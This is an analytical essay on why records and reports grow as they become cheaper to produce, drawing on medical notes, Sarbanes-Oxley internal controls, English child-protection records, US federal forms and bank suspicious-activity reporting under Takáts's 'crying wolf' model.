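White and Wastell both sat on the review's computing group, so the review does not independently confirm the fieldwork. Munro's argument about time rests partly on a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram, more time on the ICS leaves less for families, which leads to worse results and lower job satisfaction. Staff then go off sick or leave, and those who remain have larger caseloads and even less time. Each step is plausible, but the diagram shows only the direction of the effects, not their size.

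An earlier evaluation of four pilot sites, *An exemplary scheme?* (Shaw, Bell and colleagues, 2009), gives some separate support. It found substantial problems with the ICS, including its effects on how social workers used their time.

### Internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 deals with internal controls, the routines a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, a company might bar employees from approving payments they requested. Under section 404(a), managers must assess each year whether the controls work and publish their conclusion. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must test the controls and give an opinion on them. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares don't need the auditor's opinion, and neither do many newly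 listed companies.

The law created work because companies have to document their controls and show that they tested them. In 2006 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that smaller companies paid more to comply, relative to their revenue, than larger ones. According to GAO figures reported by Fox News, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. At some smaller firms, staff accountants spent up to 90% of their time on compliance. However, the fees cover the whole audit, not just the work the law added, and small companies probably paid relatively more for audits before the law too.

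The cost of the auditor's check then fell for companies of all sizes between 2004 and 2013, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Better control software may have helped, but regulators also revised the auditing standard in 2007 to remove procedures they considered unnecessary. Accounting Today reported that Christopher Cox, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Congress that the revised standard and new guidance for managers would cut small companies' costs. Companies had also finished the initial work of documenting their controls.

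In a more recent sample of 96 companies, those subject to the auditor's check paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones. When a company lost its exemption, its fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and generally levelled off the following year. The sample is too small to represent all public companies, but comparing the same company's fees before and after it lost its exemption helps separate the effect of the rule from that of company size.

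GAO's data include nothing comparable for software. Companies use the same programs for compliance and for ordinary business, so they can't easily say what share of the cost belongs to section 404. They also may not record the hours staff spend finding documents for auditors. One study that GAO reviewed suggests that better control systems save auditors work. Larger companies had more sophisticated systems, and their auditors needed fewer procedures. But large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. There is strong evidence that section 404 added paperwork, but very weak evidence on whether software increased or reduced it.

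### Did company accounts become more reliable?

The usual measure is how often companies restate, or correct, accounts they have already published. In 2013 GAO found that companies exempt from the auditor's check generally restated more often than those subject to it. Exempt companies are smaller and may have weaker accounting departments anyway. But auditors who test controls may uncover errors that would otherwise stay hidden, which would raise restatements among the companies they check, so the comparison could understate the benefit of the check.

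GAO's later study adds little evidence. It covered 100 companies that restated their financial statements in 2022 and 2023. Among those exempt from the auditor's check, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. A gap that size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The study also can't show whether the auditor's check prevents restatements, because every company in it had restated.

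Officials have mostly judged the check worth keeping. Claims Journal (2011) reported that SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million of publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection.

Academics still disagree about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025), a specialist in corporate governance, argued that the act too often puts process ahead of performance. Companies can misreport their profits despite strong controls, or report them correctly despite weak ones. *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho, 2025) describes the rest of the hearing. Abigail Allen, an accounting professor, said her research showed that the law led young companies to spend less on research and produce fewer patents. John Coates, a Harvard law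 professor, replied that the same research showed better financial reporting at most companies subject to the auditor's check.

Both could be right, since a rule can improve accounts and still cost young companies too much. There is moderate evidence that the auditor's check makes reporting more reliable. This evidence supports testing by an outsider who can publish an unfavourable opinion, but it doesn't show that longer documentation would help without such testing.

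### Twelve billion hours of federal forms

As of September 2024, the US government estimated that people and businesses spent 12.1 billion hours a year on its paperwork, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to use AI agents to speed up nuclear licensing. That is about 35 hours for every US resident, although businesses do a good deal of the work.

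The hours are estimates. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, each agency multiplies the number of responses it expects to a form by the average time it thinks one response takes, and the government adds up the results. If a million people fill in a form once a year and the agency thinks it takes half an hour, the form adds 500,000 hours to the total. If the agency later decides that 45 minutes is more realistic, the total rises by 250,000 hours even though the paperwork hasn't changed.

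Dave and colleagues report that federal requirements added about 1.6 billion hours of paperwork in the 14 months before September 2024. This implies that the total was around 10.5 billion hours in mid-2023 and grew by about 15%. US population growth of roughly 1% a year explains very little of that increase, and federal software can hardly have changed enough in 14 months to explain the rest. New requirements and revised estimates are more likely causes.

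Over longer periods, population growth matters more. If a tenth more people file the same tax form, total hours rise by a tenth, even though the form takes each person no longer. New laws also add paperwork. When Congress creates a benefit, the applications count as paperwork, though applicants may welcome the chance to apply. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, add that agencies pile new rules on old ones and seldom remove any. Officials get more blame for allowing something that later does harm than for causing delays. Rules would accumulate with or without computers, although Chaudhri and colleagues warn that applying computing tools blindly may entrench bad procedures.

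A change in the total therefore doesn't show whether software adds or saves paperwork. A better test would compare the questions on a single form, and the time people took to complete it, before and after it moved online, while the legal requirement stayed the same.

### When the state fills in the form

Some governments have used software to reduce the paperwork they require from people. In Denmark, Sweden and several other countries, the tax authority sends many people a return already filled in. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the authority, so taxpayers only have to check the figures, correct any mistakes and confirm. Someone with one job and a savings account may have nothing to add.

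The state saves these people work by reusing data it already holds, but the ICS often required a separate record on each child in a family even when much of the information was the same. Still, one assessment team told Holmes and colleagues that the ICS saved a great deal of time when a child came back to social services, because staff could find the earlier information in one place. Before, they had to contact each team that might hold some of it.

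Pre-filled tax returns save time for people with simple affairs. The saving for a whole country is less certain, because employers and banks have to supply the data and self-employed people must still provide many of the figures themselves. Pre-filling can also make returns less accurate, because people may confirm a wrong figure without reading it, much as a doctor may leave a template's default finding in a note.

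Putting a form online without pre-filling it can help the office that receives it more than the person who completes it. Dave and colleagues report that the US tax agency spent $8.65 to process a paper return in 2024 and $0.23 to process an electronic one. Those figures don't show whether electronic filing saved taxpayers any time.

Munro describes how the London borough of Hackney cut social workers' paperwork in another way. It organised staff into small units that shared their cases, and gave each unit a coordinator who entered all the data. It also reduced local procedures and redesigned its records around the family. An evaluation found that social workers in these units had more time for families and less stress. Hackney also changed its recruitment, training and management, so the evaluation can't show how much of the improvement came from moving data entry to the coordinators.

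## Why does paperwork grow when it becomes cheaper to produce?

When paperwork becomes easier to produce, it can grow for at least four reasons. People may write more because each page takes less work (the rebound effect). Payers, courts and managers may ask for more. The people who want the data may not be the ones who enter it. Old text may stay in a record because nobody has the job of deleting it.

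Paperwork grows for different reasons in different cases. For American medical notes, the best-supported explanation is the build-up of old text, though rebound probably contributes too. For companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, paperwork grew mainly because the law required more of it.

### Writing more because it is cheap

The economist William Stanley Jevons described rebound in *The Coal Question* (1865). He expected better engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal run out sooner, though many people hoped they would make it last longer. When a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton to less than a third, and their total use had then risen tenfold.

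Jevons treated household coal fires differently. He thought that if families burned less, most of the coal they saved would be left for later generations. He didn't explain why, but a family wants only so much warmth, while manufacturers kept finding new uses for cheap iron. Likewise, making records cheaper to produce should lead to many more of them only where somebody wants more.

Some of that demand appears only when the price falls. Thomas Savery's early steam engines needed so much coal that hardly anyone could afford to run one, so together they burned almost none. Similarly, few clinics would pay a typist to transcribe every consultation, but many might accept a transcript that software produces for almost nothing.

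*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) explains how economists measure rebound. Suppose an air conditioner uses 100 units of electricity a year and a better model should save 10. If the owner runs the new one more and uses one extra unit, the rebound is 10% of the expected saving. If total use ends up higher than before, economists call it backfire.

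The same reasoning works for records. Let c be the time it takes to write a fixed amount of text, such as 1,000 characters, and let Q be the amount of text people write. Suppose the two are related like this:

Q = k·c⁻ᵉ

Here k is a constant, and e measures how strongly people respond when writing gets cheaper. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in c leads to about 0.5% more text. Total writing time, T, is the amount of text multiplied by the time per unit:

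T = c·Q = k·c¹⁻ᵉ

When writing time per unit (c) falls, total writing time rises only if e is above 1. If reading speed stays the same, reader load depends only on Q, so it rises whenever e is above 0. The table shows what happens if c halves.

| e | Text written | Total writing time | Reader load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 50% | No change |
| 0.4 | Up 32% | Down 34% | Up 32% |
| 1 | Up 100% | No change | Up 100% |
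| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% | Up 183% |

For any e between 0 and 1, writers save time and readers have more to get through, as happened in the invented clinic.

Jevons's Scottish figures give an e of about 3, but only if cheaper smelting caused all the growth, which is unlikely in a country that was industrialising fast. Modern energy research gives much lower values. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, although they say the effects on whole economies are poorly understood.

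### A worked example from American notes

The figures that Bartelt and colleagues took from Epic's data can illustrate the calculation. In May 2020, clinicians spent 5.4 minutes on an average note of 4,628 characters, or 70 seconds per 1,000 characters. By April 2023 they spent 4.8 minutes on 5,002 characters, or about 58 seconds per 1,000. Writing time per character had fallen by 18% and notes had grown by 8.1%, which gives:

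e = ln(5,002 ÷ 4,628) ÷ ln(70.0 ÷ 57.6) ≈ 0.078 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 0.4

At the 2023 speed, a note of the 2020 length would have taken about 4.4 minutes, a saving of 57 seconds. Clinicians actually saved 36 seconds, so the longer notes offset a little over a third of the possible saving.

The reader has 8% more text. At 240 words a minute, the extra 374 characters take roughly 16 seconds to read, so three full readings take longer than the 36 seconds the writer saved. But readers may not have spent that time. Bartelt and colleagues also found that clinicians were spending less time reviewing charts than in 2020. They may have become quicker at finding what they needed, or left more of the text unread.

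This is an illustration, not an estimate of cause and effect. One problem is that c is time divided by length, so anything that lengthens a note without taking time makes writing look faster. If a doctor pastes in an old list of medicines, c falls because the note grew, whereas in rebound the note grows because c fell. The tenth of clinicians whose notes grew the most have an e of about 1, as if they had used all their saved time to add text, but they may have started to import more text that took no time to write.

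The answer also depends on whether Q includes the number of notes. Epic's data contain 34.6 million notes for May 2020 and 64.9 million for April 2023. Most of that increase probably has nothing to do with writing speed, because May 2020 fell early in the pandemic, when many clinics were seeing few patients. Counting the whole increase as a response to faster writing would put e above 3 and turn the partial rebound into a large backfire.

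A better test would start with a change in writing time that the doctors did not choose, such as random assignment to an AI scribe, and then measure the length of their notes. Studies of scribes so far have had mixed results. The Dutch family doctors saved time and wrote longer notes. The emergency clinicians saved about a minute per patient, but their notes were about 7% shorter, which would make e negative. So a tool can clearly save time without causing rebound.

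Gillingham and colleagues note that a rule requiring more efficient air conditioners may also change their size and price, so later sales figures reflect all of these changes. New records software usually combines several changes too. It may make typing faster, but it also adds new forms, billing prompts and an inbox. Calling all the later growth in paperwork rebound would therefore exaggerate the effect of faster writing.

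Rebound is not always bad either. Someone who buys an efficient car and drives more presumably values the extra trips. Society loses only if the harm to other people, such as pollution, outweighs the driver's benefit. A longer note harms other people mainly by taking more of their time to read.

### Being asked for more

An insurer might hesitate to demand a handwritten page of justification for every scan, but not if it knows that software can fill in most of the page. The doctor then spends less time on each item but has to supply more of them. To an outsider this looks like rebound, except that the insurer has chosen the extra text and the doctor can't leave it out.

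The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described something similar in *More Work for Mother* (1983), a history of housework in the United States. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the book, even with washing machines and vacuum cleaners, modern women spent as much time on housework as women in colonial times. The appliances had mostly replaced work done by men, children and servants, and standards of cleanliness kept rising.

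Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* describes a "small army" of researchers who reached the same conclusion, that labour-saving appliances often don't save labour. Economists still disagree about whether the hours spent on housework stayed level. The history of housework is also only an analogy for office work, where one person often raises the standard and another has to meet it.

If rising requirements explain the growth, paperwork should increase when a requirement is added and shrink when it is removed. Good evidence supports the increase. When American companies lost their exemption from the auditor's check, their audit fees rose. Clinicians in the United States also spend longer on notes than clinicians abroad who use the same software.

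The evidence on whether paperwork shrinks when requirements are reduced is mixed. Companies' audit costs fell after regulators trimmed the auditing standard in 2007, although other things had changed too. Doctors' notes kept growing after the 2021 billing reform, but that reform left other demands in place.

It is harder to show that officials and payers ask for more *because* records have become easier to produce. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Integrated Children's System were both government responses to failures. Those governments might have asked for less if staff had needed to fill in every form by hand, but neither case shows whether they would have.

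Researchers could test the idea by counting the items an insurer requires before and after its clinics get faster software, and comparing the change with the change at insurers whose clinics kept the old system. They would also need to account for fear of penalties, which can lead people to record more than anyone asked for.

### When one person writes and another benefits

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, asked why companies had lost so much money on software for groups. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) One of his examples is a program that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the staff have to keep calendars they would not otherwise need. Many don't, so the program books meetings when they are busy.

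Grudin thought companies kept paying for such tools because the managers who made the decision judged the software by how useful it would be to people like themselves. They noticed that it would save them an hour but overlooked that each member of their staff would lose one.

Grudin expected people to abandon these tools rather than produce more paperwork with them. At one organisation, the system sent automatic requests for progress reports to any employee who reported an urgent problem, and the reports were to go to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting urgent problems. When the system alerted its administrator that employees weren't using it, they wrote programs that occasionally opened files and changed the dates. The organisation eventually withdrew the system.

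The growth of paperwork also depends on the writers being unable to refuse, a possibility Grudin mentions. Programmers who had never documented their code might once have resented having to do so, but by the 1980s employers had made it part of the job. Managers can then ask for more data with little extra work of their own, and staff can save time by filling in the forms badly.

Child protection in England fits this pattern. Unlike the employees Grudin described, who abandoned their systems, social workers had to keep using the Integrated Children's System, so they took shortcuts in its forms. Sociologists call this kind of gap between official procedure and real work decoupling. The split between the people who write records and the people who benefit from them explains the poor quality of these records better than their length, most of which the government had prescribed.

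Sometimes the writer benefits and the reader does the extra work. Grudin's example is the recorded voice message. Speaking is faster than typing, but the listener can't skim a recording and must play all of it to avoid missing something important. Similarly, a doctor who pastes an old history into a note saves time but makes more work for the next reader. Writers don't have to be forced to do this, so the text can grow without any new requirement.

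Grudin thought people might accept the burden of voice messages if everyone sent and received them equally often. He gave email as an example of a tool whose benefits and burdens people generally shared equally. The writer Cal Newport now blames easy-to-send email and chat messages for interrupting the average office worker every two minutes. He gives no data to show that easier messaging caused this, but it is plausible. A sender saves time and does almost none of the work of reading the message. If everyone does the same, everyone can end up with too much to read, even though they share the burden equally.

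If this split matters, notes should grow least where writers are also the main readers. In Oregon, notes grew less in primary care than in adult specialties. Primary care doctors often see the same patients for years, so they may reread more of their own notes, which could explain the difference. But specialists differ from primary care doctors in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

### Adding without deleting

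An EHR that carries text forward keeps sentences from the last visit in each new note until someone deletes them, so removing old text takes more effort than keeping it. In a paper chart, an old sentence appears in the next note only if the doctor writes it out again.

Suppose a clinic adds six items to its note template every year and removes 10% of the existing ones. The template will settle at 60 items, because at that size the clinic removes as many as it adds. If it removes only 5% a year, the template will settle at 120 items, and if it removes none, the template will keep growing. In general, with *a* additions a year and a share *d* removed, the final size is *a* ÷ *d*. Records can therefore double in length when the removal rate halves, even if nobody adds material faster.

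People also have little personal incentive to delete paperwork. A doctor who removes a section from a shared template saves each colleague a few seconds, but may be blamed if an insurer or a lawyer later asks for that section, so leaving it in is safer.

People may also fail to think of removing things. Adams and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, ran eight experiments on this. In one, participants had to steady a Lego structure whose top layer rested on a single corner brick. They could add bricks, or remove the corner brick so that the top sat flat on the layer below. Across the experiments, people were less likely to find a useful subtraction if the instructions didn't hint at it, if they had only one attempt, or if they had to keep other things in mind. Adams and colleagues suggested this could be one reason red tape is hard to cut, but they did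 not study paperwork.

Later results are mixed. Fillon and colleagues repeated the research in 2022 and collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something, according to FORRT, whose replication atlas lists the result as a success. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) tested 58 adults and 58 children in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*. The adults showed no preference for adding in a puzzle about symmetrical patterns. In the Lego task, a preference for adding appeared only when the researchers counted solutions that mixed adding and removing as additive. Swedish adults were more likely to subtract than Americans.

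A larger study found a fairly small preference for adding. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave 751 people either a pattern puzzle to solve or a text to edit, and they could do either task by adding or removing. About 54% added. When removing was more efficient, the share fell to 40% for the patterns and 50% for the text. In the editing task, 63% of people made the text longer when the instruction used a positive verb, compared with 48% when the verb was neutral. A manager who asks staff to "improve" a form may therefore be encouraging them to lengthen it.

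AI models may also tend to add rather than remove. In the same study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, added in 96% of cases. But it usually failed to meet the editing task's length requirement, so some of its choices may have been mistakes. *More is More* (2024) also found that most of the models it tested preferred to add, but two tended to shorten summaries when asked to improve them. Newer models may behave differently.

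Even people who think of removing something may not recommend it. Barry and Adelina (2025), in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, found that advice to start something or do more was more common than advice to stop something or do less. People also rated the advice to add as more effective and easier to follow.

These experiments make it plausible that people neglect deletion, but they can't show how much this lengthens real records. The records themselves are better evidence. Repeated text made up most of the growth in Oregon's notes, and after the 2021 billing reform, notes were still long, as we would expect if sections remain until someone removes them. But old text can't explain all of the growth, because the Oregon notes also gained some new words.

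### Real need and Parkinson's law

Records may have grown because people needed more information. Patients who live longer have more illnesses and take more medicines, and investors who lost money to false accounts have good reason to want better controls. If need were the main cause, useful information should grow about as fast as the text.

A need for more documentation is unlikely to explain most of the growth in medical notes. In the available studies, Dutch doctors' treatment plans grew far more in words than in items when the doctors used a scribe, and notes in Oregon gained far more repeated text than new text, though some of the repetition was probably useful. Need is a better explanation for the paperwork under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, since there is moderate evidence that the auditor's check makes accounts more reliable.

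Another popular explanation is Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available. Taken literally, it means that total writing time never changes, so e must be exactly 1. But the Epic average is about 0.4, which means clinicians kept more than half of the time they could have saved.

The law would fit any result if its defenders could reply that doctors filled the saved minutes with other work. They could point to Wisconsin, where time in the inbox rose while time on notes hardly changed. But the same reply would let them claim that work had expanded whether or not notes got longer.

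The other explanations carry a similar risk when people combine them freely. Someone could put growth after a new rule down to the rule, and growth after its repeal down to old text that nobody deleted. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance what result would count against their explanation. A randomised trial in which a tool made writing faster but notes got no longer would count against rebound, and a growing record in which most of the added text was new would count against accumulation.

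### Which explanation fits which case

The evidence is strongest where a requirement changed for some organisations and not for others, and weakest for email.

| Case | Best explanation | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in Oregon, 2009–2018 | Adding without deleting | Most of the growth was repeated text | Moderate |
| American notes, 2020–2023 | Adding without deleting, with partial rebound | Notes grew although a billing rule had gone and each note took less time | Moderate for old text, weak for rebound |
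| Child protection records in England | Rising requirements, from people who did not fill in the forms | Government prescribed long forms, and staff skipped parts of them | Moderate |
| Internal controls at American companies | Rising requirements | Audit fees rose when companies lost their exemption | Strong |
| US federal forms | Rising requirements, with old rules left in place | Agencies add rules and seldom remove any | Weak |
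| Email and chat at work | Rebound, with readers bearing the cost | Commentary without data | Very weak |

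## When do more reports tell an overseer less?

An overseer can learn less from more reports when people file them on ever weaker suspicions and the overseer can neither investigate them all nor pick out the strong ones. Banks' reports of possible money laundering are the best case to study because economists have modelled and measured them. The evidence on whether banks over-report is mixed, and many other businesses with the same duty to report file nothing.

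### The duty to report suspicions

Money laundering means moving money made through crime so that it appears legal. Governments can't examine every payment, so they require banks to watch their customers' transactions.

Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that banks in the United States must report any cash transaction over $10,000. Criminals avoid this rule by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, so since 1996 banks have also had to report anything that looks suspicious, such as a run of deposits just under $10,000. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't learn exactly what to avoid. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a national agency that passes the promising ones to police or prosecutors. Other countries have similar systems.

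Banks face penalties for reporting too little, but not for reporting an innocent customer, even one as prominent as Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. AmSouth Bank, for example, paid $50 million for failing to file reports. A bank in doubt therefore has good reason to file, and filing mainly to avoid a penalty is called defensive reporting.

### How fines lower the bar

Takáts built a formal model of this choice. A bank pays to monitor a transaction, which gives it a useful but never certain signal about whether the money is dirty. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The agency sees only whether there is a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank's staff know about a customer. The agency then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

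Let β be the probability that a transaction is laundering, given what the bank has seen. Let I be the chance that the authorities uncover an unreported case, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank reports whenever the fine it can expect for staying silent is larger than the cost of filing:

β × I × F > c

So the bank's bar for reporting is β = c ÷ (I × F). A higher fine or a cheaper report lowers the bar.

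Takáts uses only two signals, high and low, but an invented example with three shows the effect more clearly. Banks handle 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Filing a report costs $100, and the authorities uncover one in ten of the laundering cases that banks don't report. The last three columns give the expected fine for not reporting one transfer.

| Signs of laundering | Transfers | Laundering cases | If the fine is $20,000 | If it is $100,000 | If it is $1 million |
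|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 50 | $500 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Mild | 1,800 | 40 | $44 | $222 | $2,222 |
| None | 8,000 | 10 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $125 |

With a fine of $20,000, the banks find it worth spending $100 on a report only when a transfer shows strong signs. At $100,000 they also report transfers with mild signs, and at $1 million they report every transfer.

Now suppose the agency has enough staff for 200 investigations, each of which reveals the truth. It picks reports to investigate at random, and if there are fewer than 200 reports, it uses the remaining investigations on randomly chosen unreported transfers.

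| What banks report | Reports | Laundering among them | Hit rate | Cases the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | None | 2 |
| A fifth of the transfers with strong signs | 40 | 10 | 25% | About 11 |
| All transfers with strong signs | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50 |
| Those with strong or mild signs | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 9 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2 |

When banks report every transfer, a reported transfer has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random. The agency learns no more about where to look than if no bank had reported. Society is worse off than with no reports, because the banks have still paid for monitoring and filing.

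The number of cases found rises and then falls as fines go up. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising the tax rate eventually lowers tax revenue. The hit rate alone doesn't show where on the curve a country is. The rate is 25% whether banks report every transfer with strong signs or only a fifth of them, but in the second case the agency misses most of what it could have found.

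The example works only if the agency can't tell strong reports from mild ones. If each report had an honest, accurate rating, the agency could set aside the 1,800 mild ones and find 50 cases again. But reading all 2,000 reports to sort them would take an analyst about 167 hours at five minutes each, before any investigation began.

### When reports become cheap

Banks lower their threshold for reporting in the same way if the fine stays at $20,000 and software cuts the cost of a report. At $10 a report, transfers with mild signs become worth reporting, because the expected fine for not reporting one is $44. At $2, the banks report everything. This is a kind of rebound, except that fear of a fine creates the demand for more reports. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could have this effect. At the time, a compliance officer needed between half an hour and three hours to complete a report,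 according to the American agency FinCEN.

Fines also have to be high enough to make banks monitor in the first place. If monitoring is expensive and reporting is very cheap, no single fine can make banks monitor carefully without also making them report everything. Let m be the cost of monitoring one transaction, α the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the probability that the bank's signal is right. A suitable fine exists only if:

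m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ)

If 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, the system works only when monitoring a transaction costs at most about eight times as much as filing a report. At $10 to monitor a transaction, it stops working once a report costs less than about $1.26. AI may also make monitoring cheaper, which would help, but the highest fine that avoids over-reporting still falls as reports get cheaper.

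### The American evidence and the proposed cures

Takáts tested the model against American figures. FinCEN began issuing fines for missed reports in 2002, and they rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

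This pattern fits the model, but it could have other explanations. Investigators may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Prosecutions had peaked before FinCEN issued its first fine, although fines from all sources had been rising since 1996. And if a bank's report helped convict someone of a more serious crime than laundering, the case wouldn't appear in the figures.

FinCEN's account is better evidence of why banks filed. In 2005 FinCEN reported growing concern that banks saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". It expected the trend, if it continued, to hurt the police and others who used the reports.

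Takáts proposed lower fines, or a period in which banks with a good reporting record could not be fined. He also proposed charging banks a fee for each report. Every report makes the others harder to find, and without a fee the bank that files it bears none of that burden. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to make them think before filing.

He also argued that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Agencies investigate more when the harm is greater, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to get caught. The logic holds within the model, but a government would struggle to defend lower fines after a terrorist attack. A fee would also discourage reports from businesses that already file too few.

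Takáts suspected that auditors face similar incentives under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the average annual report of a large American company had already grown from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, before Congress passed the act.

### The same reform in different countries

Between 2007 and 2010, regulators in the United States and Europe tried another way to reduce useless reports. They moved from a rule-based approach, in which banks reported whatever met standard criteria, to a risk-based approach, in which banks use their knowledge of each customer to judge what is suspicious.

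Unger and van Waarden compared the results in 2009. In most countries, including the United States, banks filed more reports and the quality of the information fell, while in the Netherlands they filed fewer and the quality rose. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) summarises Unger and van Waarden's explanation, which is that Dutch supervisors mostly taught banks how to comply, while American supervisors relied on harsh sanctions.

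That supports Takáts's view that fear of punishment drives over-reporting. But the Netherlands and the United States differ in many ways besides their fines, and a single exception can't show which difference mattered.

### What happened after inspections in Italy

Gara and colleagues had much more detailed data, covering 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them during that period. Supervisors don't choose which banks to inspect at random, so the researchers compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar uninspected banks.

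After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The Italian agency rates the risk of each report from 0 to 5, and reports rated 3 or higher rose about as much as those rated lower, by roughly 1.7 and 1.6 per bank per quarter. About half of all reports were high-risk before the inspections, and that share didn't clearly change afterwards. This suggests that banks didn't simply lower their threshold for filing, because most of the extra reports should then have been weak.

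Most of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Other inspections had no clear effect. So pressure from supervisors made banks report more, as Takáts would expect, but did not noticeably dilute the reports.

This result is evidence against the idea that any extra pressure leads to crying wolf. It is consistent with the model, in which stronger incentives improve the information until they become excessive. The typical Italian bank filed only two reports a quarter, so many banks may still have been reporting too little.

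The banks also rate the risk of their own reports. After an inspection, the share they rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, with no matching rise in the agency's ratings. The banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they may have wanted to look diligent. Either way, the result is a reason not to rely on the writer's rating to sort reports.

A high rating from the agency doesn't mean an investigation succeeded, and the agency still has 18% more to read from each inspected bank. The study's researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy, some in its financial intelligence unit, so they were evaluating their own institution's inspections.

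### Did Italian banks cry wolf after all?

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied the years from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy adopted the risk-based approach, and concluded that banks had lowered the bar and raised more false alarms.

They couldn't directly observe how much evidence banks needed before filing a report, so they compared the number of reports in each province with the number of crimes that produce dirty money, such as drug trafficking and fraud. Reports per crime rose every year, which they took as a sign that banks needed less evidence. But reports per crime would also rise if banks had become better at spotting laundering, so this measure can't distinguish over-reporting from improvement.

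The agency's own figures give a more direct test.

| Year | Share of analysed reports that the agency dismissed | Reports not analysed, relative to those received from financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 2010 | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| 2012 | 5.4% | 7.5% |

The dismissal rate nearly tripled in the first year, which fits a wave of weak reports. It then fell below its earlier level. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new computer system at the agency, which had also taken on more staff. These changes could easily explain why the backlog shrank in 2012, but it is less clear why faster processing would make the agency dismiss a smaller share of the reports it read. The rate may have fallen because banks learned the new rules. The evidence for false alarms is therefore fairly good for 2009 and 2010, and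 weak after that.

The backlog did harm whether or not the reports were weak. In its annual reports from those years, the agency complained that delays often made it hard to intercept suspicious money in time. Even a good report can wait in a queue until it is too late to act on, like a clinical note that appears after the decision it should have informed.

Because there was no good data on the laundering that banks missed, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues inferred from their own model that misses had become rarer, as we would expect if banks reported on less evidence. They also argued that requiring less evidence for a report can deter criminals, even if it produces more false alarms. In their model, launderers are deterred by the difference between the chance of being reported for a dirty transfer and the chance for a clean one.

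In the invented example, banks that report only strong signs flag 50% of the dirty transfers and 1.5% of the clean ones. Adding mild signs raises those figures to 90% and 19%, so the gap widens from about 49 percentage points to 71. If banks report every transfer, both figures reach 100% and the gap disappears, so honest customers and criminals are equally likely to be reported.

But this reasoning assumes that every report carries the same expected penalty, however many banks file. With only 200 investigations, the agency would look into half of the dirty transfers if banks reported only strong signs, but 9% if they reported mild ones too. A lower bar for reporting therefore deters criminals only if the agency can keep up with the reports or sort them well.

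The two Italian studies can both be right. Banks across the country may have filed too many weak reports while getting used to the new approach. Later, inspections may have pushed particular banks that had been doing too little.

### Australia's warning about AI-written reports

Banks have used machine learning for years to flag unusual transactions. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*, banks adopted large language models over the past two years to cut costs. These models can write the report as well as flag the transaction. Officials from the regulator, AUSTRAC, met several banks in 2025 to urge more care, and reportedly reprimanded one large bank in private.

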